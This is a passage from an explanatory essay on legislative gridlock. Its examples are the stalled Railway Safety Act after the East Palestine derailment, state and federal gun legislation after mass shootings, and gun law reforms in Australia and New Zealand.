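Krehbiel left parties out of his model, so any bill the median legislator wants gets a vote. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued that in practice the majority party's leaders keep bills off the floor when most of their own party opposes them. Suppose the majority party holds 220 seats in the House and the minority holds 215. A bill favored by all 215 minority members and 100 majority members would pass by 315 votes to 120, but the Speaker may never schedule it because the other 120 majority members oppose it. A discharge petition could still force a vote, but at least three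 majority members would have to sign it.

Legislators also block bills for reasons unrelated to the policy. The political scientist Butler describes "partisan obstruction", in which a party blocks a proposal merely because the other party made it. Passing a popular law helps the party that gets the credit, so its opponents may prefer no law to one they like. Senators also sometimes filibuster to gain something else. LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* gives the example of Senate Democrats in the late 1990s, who repeatedly held up other business to force debate on campaign finance reform.

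The model also leaves out how much people care. Suppose a safety rule would cost six railroads $100 million each and save 100 million households $10 each. The public would gain $1 billion and the railroads would lose $600 million. But no household will lobby a senator over $10, while each railroad has good reason to hire lobbyists. Senators who hear mostly from the railroads may conclude that blocking the rule is safe, even if most voters support it.

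Tests of the pivot and gatekeeping theories against voting records have given mixed results. Both theories can be right, because a bill has to get past the leaders who schedule votes and then the senators who can filibuster.

### Does polarization cause gridlock?

Polarization should make gridlock worse in Krehbiel's model because it moves the pivots apart. When the parties overlap, the 60th senator may be a moderate with a policy position of 60, but when they don't, that senator is usually an ordinary member of the minority party and may have a position of 80.

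The parties in Congress have moved apart. Jones (2001), in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*, reported that majorities of the two parties opposed each other in 39 percent of congressional votes in the 1970s, 47 percent in the 1980s and more than half after 1990. It is harder to establish whether this has reduced lawmaking.

David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) challenged the older belief that Congress stalls when one party holds the presidency and the other controls Congress. Mayhew counted important laws passed since the Second World War and found about as many under divided government as under unified government. But a count of laws leaves out the problems that Congress failed to address, so twelve major laws could be a good record if the country had 15 urgent problems and a poor one if it had 50.

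In *Polarized We Govern?*, Binder (2014) used unsigned New York Times editorials from 1947 to 2012 to list the issues on the national agenda, whether or not the newspaper favored action, and checked whether Congress and the president had acted on each one. Brookings reports that gridlock rose steadily over half a century and reached 75 percent of salient issues, defined as those the newspaper wrote about at least four times in a Congress. In an earlier article, *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96*, Binder had argued that gridlock depends heavily on disagreements within the parties and between the House and Senate, so divided government is only part of the explanation.

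One newspaper's editorials are an imperfect list of national problems. Editors may return to an issue because Congress is stuck on it, which would make gridlock on salient issues look more common than it is. But this would explain the rise in gridlock only if this tendency had grown over time. Binder cautioned that a better judgment of recent Congresses might have to wait a decade.

In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee seem to reach a more reassuring conclusion. They examined the votes on all laws enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found that the coalitions behind recent laws were nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s. They also tracked 254 majority-party priorities from 1985 to 2016. The University of Maryland reports that only 10 (4 percent) were clear successes without support from members of the minority party and its top leaders.

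These findings are compatible with Binder's. Suppose Congress faces 20 problems in each of two decades. It passes laws on 12 of them in the first decade and 5 in the second, all with votes from both parties. The laws are equally bipartisan, but gridlock has risen from 40 to 75 percent. Curry and Lee mostly study laws that passed, so their evidence can't show how many bills died for lack of the other party's votes. They wrote for the Niskanen Center that legislation now generally passes with large bipartisan majorities "or not at all". Binder's figures suggest that the second outcome has become more common.

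Krehbiel's model also predicts large bipartisan coalitions when a bill needs 60 votes. Curry and Lee add that party unity makes it hard to win over only a few members of the other party, because negotiations tend to win most of them or none. This pattern has exceptions. In December 2026, Congress sent President Trump a major overhaul of energy permitting with the votes of 46 House Democrats and 15 Senate Democrats, as The Ritz Herald reported, although some House Democratic leaders opposed it.

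Polarization has probably increased gridlock, but the evidence is weaker on how much. Party conflict also can't explain every failure. The rail safety bill had support in both parties, and a few more votes might have been enough to pass it.

### The Railway Safety Act

On February 3, 2023, a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars derailed at East Palestine, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. Days later, crews burned vinyl chloride, a carcinogen, from five tank cars to avoid an explosion. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, considered that decision flawed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *After East Palestine crash, a rail safety win but health questions remain* (2026).

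Brown and Ohio's Republican senator, J. D. Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act the next month. Senators reintroduced essentially the same bill in 2026. WPXI's *Bipartisan group of senators introduces new rail safety legislation* (2026) and *US Senators revive rail safety bill after toxic derailment* (2026) list its main provisions:

- two crew members on the largest railroads' freight trains
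- detectors for overheated bearings every 15 miles on average, instead of every 25
- a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, with lower limits in some cities
- inspections of freight cars at least every five years, and no railroad limits on how long inspectors may take
- retirement of an older type of tank car by 2027
- fines of up to $5 million for violations that cause death or serious injury

The detectors directly address the cause of the derailment, but the crew requirement is harder to connect to it. Sam Graves, the Republican chair of the House Transportation Committee, pointed out that the East Palestine train had three people in its cab (The MAHA Report, *Rail Safety Bill Clears Key Hurdle*, 2026). Rail unions had demanded two-person crews in 2022, before the accident. A second crew member might still help in other emergencies, but the accident is weak evidence for the requirement.

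The railroads' trade association, AAR (2023), said at first that it supported parts of the bill and wanted changes to others. By 2026 it called the measure "extraneous mandates under the veil of safety" that would raise costs. FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* reported the association's claim that 2025 was the industry's safest year on several measures. Supporters cite more than 3,100 derailments since East Palestine, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited a 32 percent rise in accident rates from 2013 to 2023. These figures can all be accurate, because a total doesn't show whether derailments are becoming less common, and 2025 came after the decade Cantwell cited.

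### Two votes short of cloture

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 16 votes to 11 in May 2023. The Hill's *Railway reform bill clears Senate Commerce Committee in bipartisan vote* (2023) reported that Vance and Eric Schmitt of Missouri joined every Democrat on the committee in voting for it. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, opposed the bill because of its cost to the industry.

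That September, Brown told WYSU (2023) that all 51 Democrats and seven Republicans would vote for the rail safety bill, and that he expected four or five more Republicans to join them. He blamed lobbyists for the delay. Five months later, The Intercept (2024) still counted only seven Republicans, which left the bill at 58 votes. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina said he would follow Vance's lead, but Brown complained that Vance wouldn't tell him which other Republicans supported it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate taps brakes on rail safety bill ahead of Sherrod Brown election*.

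Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, promised to schedule a vote on the bill but never did. News 5 Cleveland's *3 years after East Palestine Congress looks to take another shot* (2026) attributes this to his doubt that enough Republicans would support it. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, opposed the bill and could have used up days of the Senate's time. Meanwhile, the railroads had begun telling more than two million first responders when hazardous cargo was passing through their communities. This arguably achieved one of the bill's major goals, according to KCUR's *A flaming train derailment sparked political demands for a new safety law* (2023). The railroads' action also gave undecided senators less reason to want a law.

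The pivot model fits this outcome fairly well. The gatekeeping theory doesn't fit the Senate, where the majority party was united behind the bill, but Republican leaders in the House might have stopped it later. Electoral motives may have mattered too. Brown faced a difficult re-election, and a law responding to East Palestine would have helped him. After Trump chose Vance as his running mate in July 2024, E&E News' *Rail safety bill likely doomed despite high-profile backing* suggested that Schumer might not want to give Vance a victory and that Republican leaders might not want to help Brown. Without a vote, it is hard to know whether the Republicans who withheld support disliked the bill, feared the railroads or wanted Brown to lose. Brown lost, and the bill expired at the end of that Congress.

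### The second attempt

Brown's Republican successor, Bernie Moreno, promised in January 2025 to revive the bill. He and Jon Husted, who had taken Vance's seat, introduced a new version in February 2026 with Democratic cosponsors. A senior White House official told Spotlight PA (2026) that the administration was proud to support it.

In May, Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican, proposed adding most of the measure to a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill in Graves's committee. Trump had urged the committee to adopt it that week, and the committee did so 54–11 over Graves's opposition. It then approved the whole bill 62–2, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*. Most of the committee's Republicans supported the amendment, while only two Republicans on the Senate committee had backed the 2023 bill. Trump's endorsement probably helped,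 although the two votes involved different legislators and were three years apart.

Attaching the measure to a bill that funds roads in every district gave its opponents a reason to vote for the package anyway. But the rail provisions then had to wait for agreement on the rest of the bill. Four Senate committees each had to write part of it, and in June the senior Democrat on one of them told Roll Call that he saw no signs of life from the other three (*‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge*, 2026). In July the administration asked Congress to put the rail measure into any temporary extension of transportation funding. *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reported that Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of one of the four committees, was leaning against that request.

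The transportation bill never reached the House floor. Current funding expires on December 11, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) considers another extension much more likely than a new five-year law. Both Graves and Nehls are leaving Congress. Rick Larsen, who will probably lead the committee after the Democrats' midterm victory, has said he won't start from scratch. But Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that transportation reformers are campaigning for him to abandon the bill because it favors highways over public transit. This dispute about roads could cause the rail provisions to fail again.

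## What legislatures do after mass shootings

Congress has stalled on guns after dozens of mass shootings, as it did on rail safety after one derailment, although polls often find majorities for stricter gun laws. State legislatures are much more active, and what they pass depends heavily on which party is in charge. The clearest effect of a mass shooting on state law is that Republican-controlled legislatures pass more laws loosening gun restrictions.

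### Twenty-five years of state gun bills

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected more than 20,000 firearm bills that state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They compared these with 169 public mass shootings from 1989 to 2014. According to their slides for the paper, each shooting killed at least four people, and the list excludes gang, drug and domestic killings. The shootings caused 940 deaths, about 0.1 percent of all firearm deaths in those years.

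To isolate the effect of a shooting, the researchers compared each state with its own usual record and with other states in the same year. Suppose a state's legislators normally introduce 16 gun bills a year, about the average, and introduce 20 in the year after a shooting. If gun bills rose by 10 percent that year in states without a shooting, this state would probably have had 17.6 bills without the shooting. The shooting then accounts for the rise from 17.6 to 20, or about 14 percent.

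This reasoning works only if shootings don't tend to happen where gun legislation is about to change for other reasons. The researchers checked 32 characteristics of states, including earlier gun bills and laws, and found that only unemployment predicted shootings. The results also held when they dropped any single state.

One study found that a mass shooting leads to about 15 percent more firearm bills in the following year, or two to three extra bills in an average state. Deadlier shootings had larger effects, as did those that got more time on the evening news. Per death, a mass shooting seemed to prompt about 125 times as many bills as an ordinary gun homicide, though that estimate is imprecise.

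The results for the two parties were quite different:

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislatures | Democratic legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more (not significant) |
| Firearm laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more (not significant) |
| Laws that loosen restrictions | 115% more | About 20% fewer (not significant) |
| Laws that tighten restrictions | Almost no change (not significant) | Almost no change (not significant) |

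"Not significant" means that chance could easily have produced a difference of that size.

The 115 percent figure is less precise than it looks. The paper's statistical tables imply a rise of 123 to 135 percent, and the margin of error extends from about a third more loosening laws to nearly four times as many. The rise also started from a low base, with the average state passing only one clearly loosening law every four years. The count includes only laws that two paralegals, working from summaries, classified the same way, and they disagreed about nearly half.

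The study found that shootings raised the number of loosening laws in Republican states. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* misstated this result by describing the laws that followed shootings as more likely to loosen gun rules than to tighten them. Over the whole period, the paralegals agreed on 872 tightening laws and only 312 loosening ones, and the average effect of a shooting was too small to reverse that balance.

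Republican legislators usually defended these laws as a response to the danger. After a gunman killed ten people at Santa Fe High School in Texas in 2018, the state expanded a program that trains school staff to carry guns. If a legislator believes that armed teachers can stop an attacker, a school shooting is a reason to arm more teachers. So the parties can agree that a shooting was terrible and calls for a new law, but still vote for opposite laws.

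### Why Democratic states showed no clear effect

After a mass shooting, the number of laws tightening gun restrictions in Democratic legislatures changes by an estimated 1 percent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly a quarter to a rise of roughly a third. That range excludes a doubling like the one in Republican states but not a moderate increase, so the study doesn't show that Democratic legislatures ignore mass shootings.

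The study may also have missed some of the response, because it measures a shooting's effect only in the state where it happened. New York passed a strict gun law within five weeks of the December 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, but the study treats that law as part of the baseline for judging Connecticut. If a shooting affected every Democratic state equally, the study would seem to show no effect.

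The deadliest shootings may be an exception too. When Luca and colleagues looked only at shootings that killed ten or more people, they found significantly more laws tightening gun restrictions under both parties. That result rests on just 11 cases, each a single state in a single year, so it is suggestive at most.

Florida's Republican legislature both tightened and loosened gun laws after a former student killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland in February 2018. Within a month, it had raised the minimum age for buying a rifle from 18 to 21 and created a "red flag" procedure, which lets a judge order police to take guns from a person who seems dangerous. The following year, it allowed teachers to carry guns in school.

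Other states also tightened their rules. The Giffords Law Center, a gun-control organization cited by UCLA Anderson Review, counted 179 new gun-control measures in more than a dozen states after Parkland, some of them under Republican governors. In 2020 states passed 42 laws that tightened restrictions and 14 that loosened them. Virginia began requiring background checks on all gun sales after Democrats won its legislature.

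These counts don't refute the earlier study, because tightening laws also outnumbered loosening ones before 2014. Nobody has compared the later laws with what the same states would have passed without a shooting. But the counts do suggest that Democratic states had become more active, and that elections and better organization mattered at least as much as any single attack.

Republican states continued to loosen gun laws. Poliquin (2022) points out that Texas stopped requiring a license to carry a handgun in 2021, two years after a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso. When he wrote, Republicans controlled 30 state legislatures, and none of those states banned assault weapons.

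### Do shootings change minds?

Mass shootings could still reduce disagreement among voters even if they polarize legislators. Newman and Hartman (2019), in *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control*, used a 2010 survey of about 54,000 Americans to test whether people who lived closer to a past mass shooting were more likely to want stricter gun laws. They adjusted for party, ideology, local murder rates, the number of nearby gun shops and many other factors. They estimated that someone living in a ZIP code where a mass shooting had happened had a 39 percent chance of wanting stricter laws, compared with 32 percent for someone living as far away as possible.

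The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats, Republicans and independents. It was stronger for shootings with many victims and weakened after about ten years.

Shootings were slightly more common in liberal, fairly urban places, so some of the difference could reflect who lives there. A better test is to survey the same people before and after a nearby shooting. Newman and Hartman did this with a smaller survey and again found support for stricter gun laws rose.

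David Barney and Brian Schaffner reanalyzed that survey and disagreed, finding that a nearby shooting had almost no effect on average support for gun control because Democrats became more supportive and Republicans less. Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don’t Lead to Gun Control* (2019) describes a cycle in which each shooting pushes the parties further apart without shifting national opinion either way.

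Newman and Hartman (2019), in *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data*, admitted that they had mistakenly counted some shootings that happened after the interviews. But of the 2,592 people whom Barney and Schaffner counted as newly exposed to a shooting, 70 percent had already lived within 100 miles of one in the previous ten years. Newman and Hartman argued that including these people would hide the effect if a first shooting changes people's minds and later ones add little.

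Newman and Hartman therefore removed everyone with an exposure in the previous five years, which left about 930 newly exposed people. The rise in support returned, with the odds of favoring stricter laws 27 to 41 percent higher depending on the method. But when they used the first of those methods and extended the cutoff to ten years, the increase shrank to 5 percent and was no longer statistically significant. This is a problem for their argument because the stricter rule should have made the effect of a first shooting easier to see, and it still left about 775 newly exposed people.

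It is uncertain whether a nearby shooting increases people's support for gun control, and any increase is small. Newman and Hartman note that support in national polls jumped after the Columbine and Sandy Hook shootings but soon fell back to its earlier trend.

People divide by party more clearly in how they talk about shootings than in how they answer surveys. In *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media* (2019), Dorottya Demszky and colleagues studied 4.4 million tweets about 21 mass shootings, estimating users' party from the politicians they followed. Democrats wrote more about the victims and the need for new laws, while Republicans wrote more about the shooter and the facts of the attack. Most of the difference came from how people described the same topics, including whether they called a shooter a "terrorist" or "crazy".

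People who tweet about shootings are probably more political than most, so their tweets may exaggerate how divided the public is. The division in the tweets still helps to explain Barney and Schaffner's result. A Republican who reads mainly about one disturbed man has little reason to support a rule for every gun owner, and may see calls for one as a threat.

### Do voters punish anyone?

Legislators might respond even to a divided public if shootings cost them votes. Laura García-Montoya, Ana Arjona and Matthew Lacombe reported in 2022 that a "rampage-style" school shooting raised the Democratic vote share in its county by about 5 percentage points. In *Sticking to One's Guns*, Yousaf (2021) studied mass shootings of all kinds and found that Republicans lost 1.7 points in the counties where the shootings occurred.

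Hans Hassell and John Holbein think these effects are mostly an illusion. Shootings are more common in growing, populous counties, which were already becoming more Democratic. Suppose the Democratic share in one such county rises by 2 points at every election, while it stays flat in the rest of the country. If a shooting happens there, a simple comparison will attribute the next 2-point rise to the shooting, even though it would have happened anyway.

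Hassell and Holbein tested the usual method of measuring how shootings affect elections by applying it to elections held before the shootings. It appeared to show effects on elections up to 20 years earlier, which is impossible. Once they allowed for each county's existing trend, the large effects disappeared. In LSE's *Despite past evidence new research shows gun violence has little impact* (2024), they conclude that mass shootings have little to no effect on election outcomes, though they can't say why.

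Their criticism is convincing for the 5-point estimate but less decisive for Yousaf, who got similar results by comparing successful mass shootings with failed ones. Places where attacks failed may have had similar political trends to places where they succeeded. But even a real loss of 1.7 points in a few counties would not threaten most Republican legislators, who represent safe seats.

Gun-rights groups seem to take the risk of a backlash more seriously. Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue (2025) found that pro-gun political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money, gave 30 percent more to House candidates in districts that had a fatal school shooting. They didn't significantly increase their giving after other mass shootings. A backlash is rare, so the groups may be giving only as a precaution, or their money may help prevent one.

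### Why a minority of gun owners can win

A legislator who wants to be re-elected has to consider how many people will change their vote over guns, which a normal opinion poll doesn't measure. Suppose 60 of 100 voters favor a background-check bill and 40 oppose it. If 5 percent of the supporters and 20 percent of the opponents would vote against a legislator over this issue alone, the legislator would lose 3 votes by opposing the bill and 8 by supporting it, so siding with the minority is safer.

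Surveys suggest that opponents of gun control have long been more politically active than supporters. Luca and colleagues cite research from 1981 in which opponents were more likely than supporters to write letters or donate money for their cause. They also cite the political scientist Kristin Goss, who reported in 2006 that gun-control organizations had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights group.

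The NRA draws influence from its members as well as from campaign money. Lacombe argued in *Firepower* (2021) that the organization spent decades using its magazine, training courses and clubs to teach gun owners to see themselves as a group with shared values and enemies. Its members then contacted legislators whenever it warned them of a threat. After a mass shooting, such a threat appears almost immediately in the form of a proposed gun restriction.

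Gun ownership doesn't seem to explain how legislatures respond to mass shootings. Luca and colleagues estimated gun ownership from the share of suicides that involved a firearm, and found that states with more guns did not respond differently. The measure is crude, but the result suggests that organization and party matter more.

Gun-control supporters have tried to close the gap. Sandy Hook led to the founding of Everytown for Gun Safety, backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. Everytown spent more than $15 million on state races in 2020, according to UCLA Anderson Review, and helped Democrats win the Virginia legislature. In the example above, if 15 percent of the bill's supporters would vote on the issue instead of 5 percent, the legislator would lose 9 votes by opposing it and still lose 8 by supporting it. The legislator would then have an incentive to support the bill, even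 though nobody's opinion of it had changed.

Opponents of gun restrictions also continued to organize. By then, more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had passed resolutions against enforcing such restrictions.

### The background-check vote of 2013

Sandy Hook was about as strong a test as possible of whether Congress would pass gun legislation after a mass shooting. The gunman killed 20 young children and six adults, President Obama had just won re-election, and polls found that close to nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers.

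Federal law required licensed dealers to run background checks but exempted private sellers. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, both had high ratings from the NRA. They proposed requiring checks for sales at gun shows and through online advertisements, but not for transfers between relatives and friends. To reassure gun owners, their amendment also prohibited a federal gun registry.

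On April 17, 2013, the Manchin-Toomey amendment, which would have expanded background checks on gun buyers, received 54 votes to 46 in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Four Republicans voted for it, and four Democrats from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota voted against it. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, supported the amendment but also voted no so that he could bring it back later under Senate rules.

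The NRA had told senators that it would count the vote in its ratings. This probably mattered most to the four Democrats who voted no, since they represented rural states with many gun owners. Two of them, Mark Begich and Mark Pryor, still lost their seats the next year. Toomey, who had supported background checks, won re-election in 2016. Senators may have overestimated the political danger of doing so.

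The 60-vote threshold also blocked an amendment that would have loosened federal gun law. On the same day, 57 senators voted to make states honor concealed-carry permits from other states, three more than had voted for background checks. Both measures had enough votes to pass by simple majority.

### The compromise of 2022

In May 2022 a white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Ten days later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Just after Uvalde, Poliquin wrote that a major law would probably need votes from ten Republican senators, and that many Republican senators represented voters who opposed gun control. A month later, fifteen Republican senators voted for the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act.

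Four senators led the negotiations: the Democrats Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, and the Republicans John Cornyn of Texas and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, encouraged the talks and voted for the bill, which the Senate passed 65–33 on June 23. The House passed it 234–193 the next day, with 14 Republicans joining every Democrat, and President Biden signed it on June 25.

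The law did several things:

- required a longer background check for buyers under 21, including a search of juvenile records
- clarified which sellers must get a dealer's license and run checks
- barred people convicted of violence against a dating partner from having guns, in most cases for five years
- made gun trafficking, and buying a gun on behalf of someone else, specific federal crimes
- provided billions of dollars for mental health care, school safety and state programs such as red flag laws

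The negotiators left out most of what Democrats wanted. Two weeks earlier, the House had voted to raise the minimum age for buying semiautomatic rifles to 21 and to ban high-capacity magazines. The bill omitted both measures, as well as universal background checks and a ban on assault weapons.

The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 was the first major federal gun-safety law in almost three decades, and it passed largely because of what it contained. The NRA opposed the bill but had a harder time persuading most adult gun owners that it was a threat, because they would notice no difference. Scandals over its leaders' spending had also weakened the NRA. Much of the bill funded schools and clinics, which Republicans could support while arguing that mental illness was the real problem. Democrats could accept that explanation, or at least agree to the funding, in exchange for the new background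 checks.

Most of the Republican votes came from senators who would not soon face angry gun owners at the polls. Four of the fifteen were retiring, and only two, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Todd Young of Indiana, were on the ballot that November. Cornyn, who was not up for reelection until 2026, was booed at his state party's convention during the negotiations.

### What the Trump administration did with the law

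Much of the 2022 act was spending, so a later administration could weaken it without Congress repealing anything. In April 2025 the Education Department said it would end about $1 billion in grants that the act had funded to put more psychologists and counselors in schools. It objected that the Biden administration had used the grants to promote diversity goals. Sixteen states sued, and that December a federal judge ruled the cancellations unlawful. The act had also funded local programs that try to prevent shootings, and the Justice Department canceled many grants to such programs.

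In April 2025 the federal firearms agency also began reviewing a 2024 Biden administration rule that used the act's new definition of a gun dealer to require many people who sold guns online or at gun shows to run background checks. That requirement is close to what Manchin and Toomey proposed in 2013. Presidents can remove or restore the rule with equal ease, but the longer checks on buyers under 21 are more secure because Congress wrote them into the statute.

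In July 2025, Republicans in Congress used the special budget procedure to get around the 60-vote threshold and cut the $200 federal tax on silencers and short-barreled rifles to zero, starting in January 2026. They also wanted to end the registration requirement for these items, but the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, decided that this didn't qualify as a budget matter. Owners still have to register them, although the tax that justified the registry in 1934 is now zero.

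## Gun reform after Port Arthur and Christchurch

Few of the Republican senators who voted for the 2022 US gun law had to face gun owners at the next election. Australia's conservative leaders had less protection from voters in 1996, when they banned rifles and shotguns that many of their own rural supporters owned. New Zealand passed a similar ban in 2019 with one vote against it. Both countries have since passed gun laws that divided their parties, and comparing these with the earlier laws suggests what the first reforms depended on.

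### Twelve days in 1996

On April 28, 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. He had never held a gun license and had bought one of his three guns through a newspaper advertisement, according to the National Archives of Australia. John Howard had been prime minister for less than two months. He led a coalition of the Liberals, who are Australia's main conservative party, and the smaller Nationals, who mostly represent rural areas.

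Gun ownership is mainly a matter for the states, so Howard needed their agreement. He called an emergency meeting in Canberra, and twelve days after the massacre the state and territory governments accepted the National Firearms Agreement. In PM Transcripts' *Transcript of the Prime Minister the Hon John Howard MP Press Conference* (1996), he announced a ban on automatic and semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, along with a national approach to licensing and registration. Buyers would also have to wait 28 days for a gun. The federal government bought the banned weapons from their owners and paid for them with a temporary increase in the tax that helps fund public health insurance. Owners handed in more than 600,000 guns.

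National gun rules had been proposed before the Port Arthur massacre. SSAA's *How Howard fast-tracked the NFA*, an account from a shooters' association, describes an earlier attempt that stalled because several states objected, particularly Tasmania and Queensland. After Port Arthur, Tasmania stopped objecting. Many city voters had wanted stricter laws for some time. In a 1995 local ballot in North Sydney, 93.1 percent of voters favored gun reform, according to The Conversation's *The arguments that carried Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*. One urban district can't represent the whole country, but the result suggests that some demand for reform existed before the massacre.

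### The referendum threat

Each state still had to put the agreement into its own law. Queensland, Western Australia and the Northern Territory held out because they wanted to let owners keep pump-action shotguns after "crimping" them, a modification that limits how many cartridges the magazine holds. According to a press report in *Citation(s) from the Gun Policy News media archive*, the three governments had urged compromise with the gun lobby, which was threatening to retaliate in vulnerable rural seats, but they gave in about a week after Howard warned that he would call a national referendum. Western Australia's representative confirmed at a press conference, recorded by PM Transcripts, that Howard had raised the possibility of a referendum.

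A referendum could have amended the Constitution to give the federal Parliament power over guns. It would have needed a majority of all voters and majorities in at least four of the six states, and Australians had rejected most earlier proposals. Howard later called it his "nuclear option" and said he thought it would have passed. He may have been too confident, but the threat could work even if the outcome was uncertain, because a state premier who refused to give in would have had to campaign against a popular reform to keep crimped shotguns legal, and could have lost the state's power over guns altogether.

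Howard needed eight state and territory governments to agree to his reforms, whereas the United States Congress can regulate guns directly, without asking any state. This doesn't fit the common view that reform was easy in Australia because its political system has fewer obstacles.

### Rural anger and the Queensland election

Most Australians supported the agreement, but many farmers and recreational shooters did not. Howard defended it at public meetings and wore a bulletproof vest to one. Tim Fischer, the Nationals' leader, told SBS that protesters had burned an effigy of him outside a hall in Queensland. The federal Labor leader, Kim Beazley, backed Howard without reservation, so rural voters who wanted to punish the government had no major party to turn to.

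The pressure was strongest in Queensland, where a National-Liberal coalition had governed since February. Mason (1996), in *Nationals divided over gun control*, reported that the state's police minister, Russell Cooper, thought the issue could split the National Party. He and other coalition politicians received death threats. On May 17, Premier Rob Borbidge banned National MPs from criticizing the gun laws in public. The ban stopped voters from hearing a respectable conservative case against the laws from elected Nationals, but it also left some rural supporters feeling that nobody represented them.

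Pauline Hanson founded One Nation in 1997, and the new party did well among these voters. In June 1998 it won 11 seats in Queensland's parliament, while Labor won 44, the Nationals 23 and the Liberals 9 (Mason, 1998, *Borbidge seeks deal with Hanson*). Borbidge lost office. He told the state parliament the following year that his party's inability to influence the gun debate had clearly helped reduce its support, but he still thought a very large majority of Australians favored the core of the laws (Borbidge, 1999).

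Guns weren't the only reason for the defeat. One Nation also campaigned against immigration, and the Australian Institute for Progress' *Why Crisafulli should study Borbidge govt, not Newman government* notes that Howard was planning an unpopular sales tax at the time. Howard won re-election that October. The gun laws therefore hurt conservatives, but the damage is hard to measure, and a state premier seems to have suffered more of it than the prime minister who had designed the policy.

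Gun deaths in Australia gradually fell over the next 25 years, although Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Firearms in Australia* says it is debatable whether the agreement caused the fall.

### Christchurch and the 119–1 vote

On March 15, 2019, a white supremacist attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and killed 51 people. Six days later, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern of the center-left Labour Party announced a ban on most semi-automatic weapons. According to the Hugo Group, the government introduced the bill on April 2, a committee reported on April 8, and the bill completed its final stages in Parliament on April 10.

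New Zealand's Parliament passed the Firearms Amendment Bill by 119 votes to 1, as RNZ's *Gun law change* reported. Ardern told members that she had rarely seen Parliament come together like this, according to RNZ's *Firearms Amendment Bill passes final reading in Parliament* (2019).

Ardern didn't need the votes of National, the main conservative party, to pass the ban. Labour and its two partners, New Zealand First and the Greens, held 63 of the 120 seats in the single-chamber parliament. National's support mattered because it meant that a future National government would find it awkward to make the weapons legal again.

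David Seymour cast the only vote against. He was then the sole member from ACT, a small party that favors limited government, and he argued that haste had made an already unworkable law worse. According to the Otago Daily Times column *So near but so far from unanimity on firearms reform*, some other parties were also reluctant, so the vote overstated their agreement. Seymour's stand attracted Nicole McKee, a spokeswoman for the Council of Licensed Firearms Owners. She joined ACT and entered Parliament in 2020, when the party grew from one seat to ten. ACT was now in a similar position to a new party in Queensland that had benefited from opposing a law both major parties supported, although ACT had other ways to attract voters.

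### New Zealand's second and third laws

The agreement broke down over the government's next bill, which it introduced in September 2019 and passed in June 2020. The bill created a firearms registry and tightened licensing. National and ACT voted against it.

When National voted against the registry bill, time had passed since the attack and an election was close, but the bill also differed in substance from the 2019 ban. The ban covered a type of weapon that most hunters and farmers could do without, while the registry placed a continuing duty on every licensed owner, including those who had never owned a semi-automatic. A party could consistently think the ban necessary and the registry excessive, so National's change of vote doesn't prove that its earlier support was only a response to grief.

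After the 2023 election, National formed a government with ACT and New Zealand First, and McKee became the minister responsible for rewriting firearms law. She complained in the New Zealand Government's *Licenced firearm owners heard with improvements to Arms Bill* (2026) that the previous government had rushed its changes through and treated licensed owners as villains. Her own bill, which moved far more slowly, had its first reading in December 2025, spent six months in committee and passed on July 29, 2026.

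The new Arms Act moves licensing from the police to a separate regulator, bars gang members from holding licenses and makes compliance easier for businesses and pest controllers. It leaves the central part of the 2019 reform in place, keeping the registry and the restrictions on semi-automatics, even though McKee, the minister responsible, entered politics through opposition to these laws. The New Zealand Labour Party (2025) claimed that McKee had campaigned to deregulate military-style semi-automatics and that pressure from Labour and safety advocates had stopped her. Labour had a reason to take the credit, however, and McKee's coalition partners may not have wanted to reopen the question.

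The opposition agreed with much of the bill but voted against it because of the new regulator. Scott Willis, a Green member who hunts and owns guns, called the agency a $65 million waste and said police were the right people for the job. He also warned that a new government would probably amend the law again. The election on November 7, 2026, made that less likely in the near future. The coalition won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, while the three parties of the left won 58, according to *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026). National has begun looking for a fourth partner.

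### Bondi Beach

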